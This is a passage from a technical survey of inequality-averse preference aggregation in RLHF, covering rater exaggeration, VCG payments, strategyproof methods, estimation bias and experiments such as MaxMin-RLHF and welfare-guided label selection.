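With a negative α, exp(αt) shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so a rater's praise can never raise W by more than −log(1 − p_i)/|α|. Each satisfied rater in the example has a marginal weight p_i of 4.5 per cent, which limits the increase to 0.05 points. Complaints can lower W without limit, and once a complaint is large enough to dominate the sum, each further point of complaint lowers W by almost a full point. A rule that gives priority to people who are badly served will also give it to people who falsely claim to be.

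Exaggeration can change which response wins. In the running example, B wins under the exponential function at α = −1, but rater 1 prefers C to B and likes A best. Rating C higher doesn't help, because no rating from rater 1 could raise C above 0.97, and B has 1.00. But rater 1 can put C first by lowering the rating for B from 1 to 0.7. If rater 1 reports −2 for both B and C, A wins, although it comes last on the sincere ratings. The plain average can also be manipulated. A wins under it on the sincere ratings, but rater 3 can make B win by raising the rating for B from 1 to 5.

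Raters who only make comparisons can also exaggerate, by choosing more consistently than their preferences warrant. Someone who prefers a response by 0.5 points would sincerely choose it 62 per cent of the time. If they choose it 99 times out of 100, a reward model fitted to their answers estimates a gap of 4.6 points. Rescaling by range limits this because no gap can exceed the full range. The two-anchor method gives raters a new way to exaggerate, since claiming to see hardly any difference between the two benchmarks inflates all their other gaps.

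*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) discusses a related sensitivity under differential privacy, which requires that no one person's data have much influence on a result. It adopts the sum as its objective partly because one person with a welfare of 0 reduces both the Nash product and the minimum to 0, whatever everyone else's welfare is. The exponential function is more sensitive to one person than the sum, but less sensitive than the Nash product or the minimum. Suppose 1,000 people rate a response on a scale from 0 to 10 and everyone gives it a 10. If one person switches to 0, the average falls by 0.01. The exponential value falls by 0.06 at α = −0.3 and by 3.1 at α = −1.

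A lower limit on ratings hides the most serious losses, but it also restricts how much a dishonest rater can gain by inventing one.

### Paying for honesty

Park and colleagues give an example of exaggeration with probability reports. One labeller believes the first of two answers has a probability of 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent, while all the others report 20 and 80 per cent. At α = −∞, the pooling rule takes the lowest probability reported for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100 per cent. If the dissenting labeller reports honestly, the lowest probabilities are 20 and 40 per cent, so the first answer gets one third after rescaling. If the labeller instead reports 13/15 (about 87 per cent) for the first answer, it gets 60 per cent, which matches the labeller's true opinion.

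This lie also lowers the labeller's probability for the second answer, because each labeller's probabilities must add up to 1. The lowest probability for the second answer therefore falls from 0.4 to 2/15, while the lowest for the first stays at 0.2. The number of other labellers makes no difference. The effect is smaller at less extreme values of α. With ten labellers, the same lie raises the first answer's share from 0.23 to 0.29 at α = −1, and from 0.23 to 0.26 at α = 0.

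Park and colleagues propose to remove the incentive with payments based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. The pooled opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from all the reports, for a measure of distance that matches α. Each labeller then pays

(the others' total distance from the pooled opinion) − (the smallest total distance they could have had).

The second term doesn't depend on the labeller's own report. A labeller who wants both a low payment and a pooled opinion close to their own should therefore prefer the pooled opinion that minimises everyone's total distance, with their own true opinion included. The pooling rule minimises this total if the labeller reports honestly. In the example with ten labellers and α = −1, the lie brings the pooled opinion 0.087 closer to the dissenter's but raises the payment by 0.20.

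The scheme assumes that the chosen distance captures exactly how labellers care about the result, and that money can compensate for that distance at a known rate. Someone must also have the power to charge them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do so through taxes, or a company could adjust what it pays its labellers. The scheme also has a fairness problem, since labellers pay for changing the result at other people's expense and those with unusual opinions therefore pay most. In the same example, the dissenter pays about 80 times as much as each of the others even if everyone is honest. A developer who chose a negative α to protect minorities might hesitate to charge them for disagreeing.

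### Honesty without payments

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what a developer can achieve without payments, which they regard as often impractical. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting. Neither worst-group training nor the reward-summing version of Zhong and colleagues' method is strategyproof. With the second method, a single dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

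Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, under which no labeller gains by misreporting, may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare with k labellers, even with unlimited data. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. According to that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either can give low average welfare, because the fixed voter may disagree with everyone else and the two options may both be nearly worthless.

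The median avoids this result in special cases. Conitzer and colleagues note that it is strategyproof for raters who only want to bring a response's collective rating closer to their own. But a rater who cares about which response wins can still benefit from lying. Suppose one rater gives response A a 5 and response B a 4, while the other two raters give A a 3 and a 7, and B a 6 and a 7. The medians are 5 for A and 6 for B, so B wins. If the first rater falsely gives A a 7, A's median rises to 7 and A wins.

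Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the weights that labellers place on each feature, such as length or formality. They assume that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. The best policy then makes each feature as high or as low as possible, depending only on the sign of its median weight. A labeller who likes long answers already moves the median in that direction and gains nothing by exaggerating. Because training has to estimate the weights, this protection against lying is only approximate, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons. With an odd number of labellers, the method is a majority vote on each feature, so a minority with much more at stake can be outvoted.

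### How estimation errors turn into weight

Even honest answers leave errors in the estimated rewards. Suppose that the reward model estimates rater i's reward as r_i + e_i, where e_i is a normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a variance of s². The plain average of the estimates is correct on average. In the exponential function, the error multiplies rater i's term by exp(α e_i), and the average of this factor is exp(α²s²/2), which is greater than 1. With many raters, the sum grows by about the same factor. Taking logarithms and dividing by α gives

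W(estimated) ≈ W(true) − |α|s²/2.

At α = −1, estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1 point lower the collective reward by about half a point. This bias comes from the apparent inequality that the errors create between raters, so it is smaller with few raters and disappears with one.

If the errors were equally large for all raters and all responses, they would lower every collective reward by the same amount and the ranking would not change. In practice, the model estimates some raters' ratings more accurately than others'. Suppose one group's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and another's a standard deviation of 2, as might happen if the second group supplied a quarter as many comparisons. At α = −1, the first group's terms grow by a factor of 1.65 and the second's by 7.4, which multiplies the second group's weight relative to the first by 4.5. At α = −0.3, its relative weight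 rises by only 14 per cent.

This extra weight may not help the second group, because the policy will also avoid responses that the model wrongly predicts the group will dislike. A developer who can estimate the error variance s_i² for each rater can remove the bias by dividing that rater's term by exp(α²s_i²/2).

Some errors have the opposite effect. Many training methods pull uncertain predictions towards the average, so the predictions for a group about which little is known resemble everybody else's. The true rewards are then more spread out than the predictions, so the estimated W is too high by about |α|s²/2 and the group gets too little weight. The developer needs to know which kind of error the reward model makes before correcting for it.

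Errors also affect the minimum rule. If ten groups are equally well served and their estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation, the lowest estimate is on average 1.5 standard deviations too low. Training would then concentrate on whichever group the model happened to underestimate most. The estimated sum, by contrast, is unbiased for any response chosen in advance, though a search for the response with the highest estimated sum tends to find one that the model overrates.

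### Training for the worst-off group

The best-known experiments on inequality-averse training use the minimum, the limit of the exponential function as α goes to −∞. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first sort people into groups. They assign each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, refit the models, and repeat. Training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy in its favour, so the rule works at the policy level.

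In the first experiment, the small language model GPT-2 continued film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80 per cent of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. A single reward model trained on all the data produced positive but long-winded reviews, while worst-group training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences hardly conflict, so a compromise is easy.

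The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators, and covered three pairs of groups with different preferences. With equal group sizes, a single reward model predicted the choices of both groups in the first pair about 70 per cent of the time. When one group outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, its accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

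GPT-4 also judged the trained models, comparing their answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won, by the standards of groups A and B. Where the groups differ in size, B is the minority.

| Training | Pair 1: A, B | Pair 2: A, B | Pair 3: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
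| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8, 44.0 | 55.6, 51.7 | 55.6, 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8, 48.0 | 52.1, 49.4 | 58.1, 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

Worst-group training gave the minorities much better results than a single reward fitted to unequal groups, and the majorities did almost as well. But the group models had learned from equal numbers of people, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, group B gained 2 to 8 points and group A gained 1 to 2. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

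The comparison also changes two things at once. Worst-group training fits a separate reward for each group and takes the minimum, while the alternative pools everyone's data. Without a third policy trained on the average of the separate rewards, we cannot tell how much taking the minimum contributed. The algorithm also compares the groups' fitted rewards directly, without putting them on a common scale. Preference comparisons don't determine each group's zero point, so an arbitrary constant may have decided which group counted as worst off.

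### Minorities with little data

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. With worst-group training, the two groups fared about equally well only when the minority's share was at least about 20 per cent. Below that, the minority's scores fell far short of those achieved by a policy trained on the true rewards. The objective still favoured the minority, but the reward model no longer estimated the minority's preferences accurately. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the error in a group's estimated reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group with a hundredth as many comparisons as another has errors ten times as large.

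Their remedy resembles the shared features that Park and colleagues use, but it requires each group's reward to be a weighted average of rewards for a small set of shared traits. The researchers tested this on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, and report win rates up to 20 per cent higher than with the original method. They also describe the original method as suboptimal for both groups when the minority is small, which suggests better estimates can help the minority without hurting the majority.

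Weighted averages of the same traits also give the groups something like a common unit, because no group can multiply all its rewards by 10. This is a modelling assumption that the data cannot confirm. Another of their results shows how much such assumptions matter, because in their setting the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose rewards spread probability most evenly over the responses. Such a group may have mild preferences or answer inconsistently, and neither means the model serves it badly.

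A developer can avoid part of the conflict if the system can identify a user's group. Brodkey and colleagues point out that assistants with user accounts already have access to custom instructions and stored memories. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can train a separate policy for each. Overlapping groups are harder to serve because a person who belongs to two of them still receives only one policy.

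### Products of rewards

Other experiments replace the sum with a product. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, half of the 24 parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The researchers therefore pooled the comparisons in two ways, either counting every comparison equally or giving every party equal total weight. Weighting the parties equally did not close the gap to the policy trained for the Nash product, so the unequal amounts of data were not the main cause of the gap.

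The Nash policy also came closer than the comparison-weighted pooled policy to the best possible average and lowest rewards, so helping the worst-off parties did not reduce the average relative to pooling. As with worst-group training, however, the researchers did not compare the Nash policy with one that maximised the average of the separately learned rewards. The parties were artificial, and their true rewards shared a scale from the start.

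*GTAlign* (2025) compares a linear combination of the user's welfare and the language model's welfare with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies powers of the two. The product achieved the highest social welfare of the four reward designs tested, with an average improvement of 7.2 per cent across tasks. On most tasks it also did better on measures of whether one party could gain without a loss to the other. The experiment supports using products to balance two goals in training, but it does not test whether they handle disagreement among people well.

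### Choosing whose preferences to label

A welfare function can also guide the collection of data. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who lets an AI model predict most people's choices and can afford human labels for only some of the comparisons. Their method spends the budget where it adds most to

w_1 h(U_1 + 0.5) + … + w_n h(U_n + 0.5), where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ.

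Here U_i is 1 minus the average squared error in person i's labels, so it measures how accurately the data represent that person. The objective belongs to the power family, with ρ in place of 1 − η. It is a weighted sum at ρ = 1, and lower values of ρ favour people whom the data represent badly. The method estimates the errors using three other language models, then buys one label at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most estimated welfare. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the exact maximum of the estimated objective.

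Their main experiments use written personas with synthetic preferences in place of human labels. The table gives the average U_i, in per cent, for one collection of personas from Africa when the developer can buy labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons. The target group is a random tenth of the personas, and their weight is doubled in the last row.

| Labels | All personas | Lowest tenth | Target group |
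|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random purchases | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare-based, ρ = 1, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Welfare-based, ρ = −5, double weight for target | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement for the lowest tenth came from finding the labels that the AI model was likely to get wrong, and the plain average found them just as well. Across the four main collections, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 with equal weights raised accuracy for the lowest tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. Inequality aversion made more difference when the target group had double weight, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points for the lowest tenth and by about half a point on average. This left the target group worse off, which would otherwise have used more than a third of the budget.

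The effect is small with equal weights because the lowest values of U_i start close to the average. In the African collection, U_i is initially 0.82 on average and 0.77 in the lowest tenth. After the shift of 0.5, even ρ = −5 gives a persona at 0.77 only about 1.25 times the marginal weight of one at 0.82. Over such a narrow range, an exponential function with α of about −4.6 per unit of U_i, or −0.046 per percentage point, would give almost the same weights.

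Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the resulting data. In two collections, they tried four welfare settings, which changed each measure of how well the policy predicted the personas' preferences by at most 0.13 points. Choosing labels by their method instead of at random improved the results by at least 0.37 points. Thirteen human raters, judging on behalf of imaginary users, also ranked answers from four policies by how well they suited a given persona. On average, they ranked the policy with 20 per cent purchased labels about as high as one trained on all the true labels, although they put the policy with all the true labels first more often.

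U_i has the same range for everyone and an exact zero, so the study avoids the problem of comparing people's scales. It can do this because it measures how accurately the data record each person's preferences, not how much each person benefits from the answers. Even if the data record someone's preferences perfectly, that person may still receive answers that suit someone else.

None of these experiments varies α from 0 downwards while keeping fixed a set of individual reward models from real people who disagree, so the size of the gain for badly served people, and of the loss to everyone else, has not been measured. Park and colleagues trained with the exponential function at several values of α but published only sample summaries, and the other studies use the minimum, a product or a power function.
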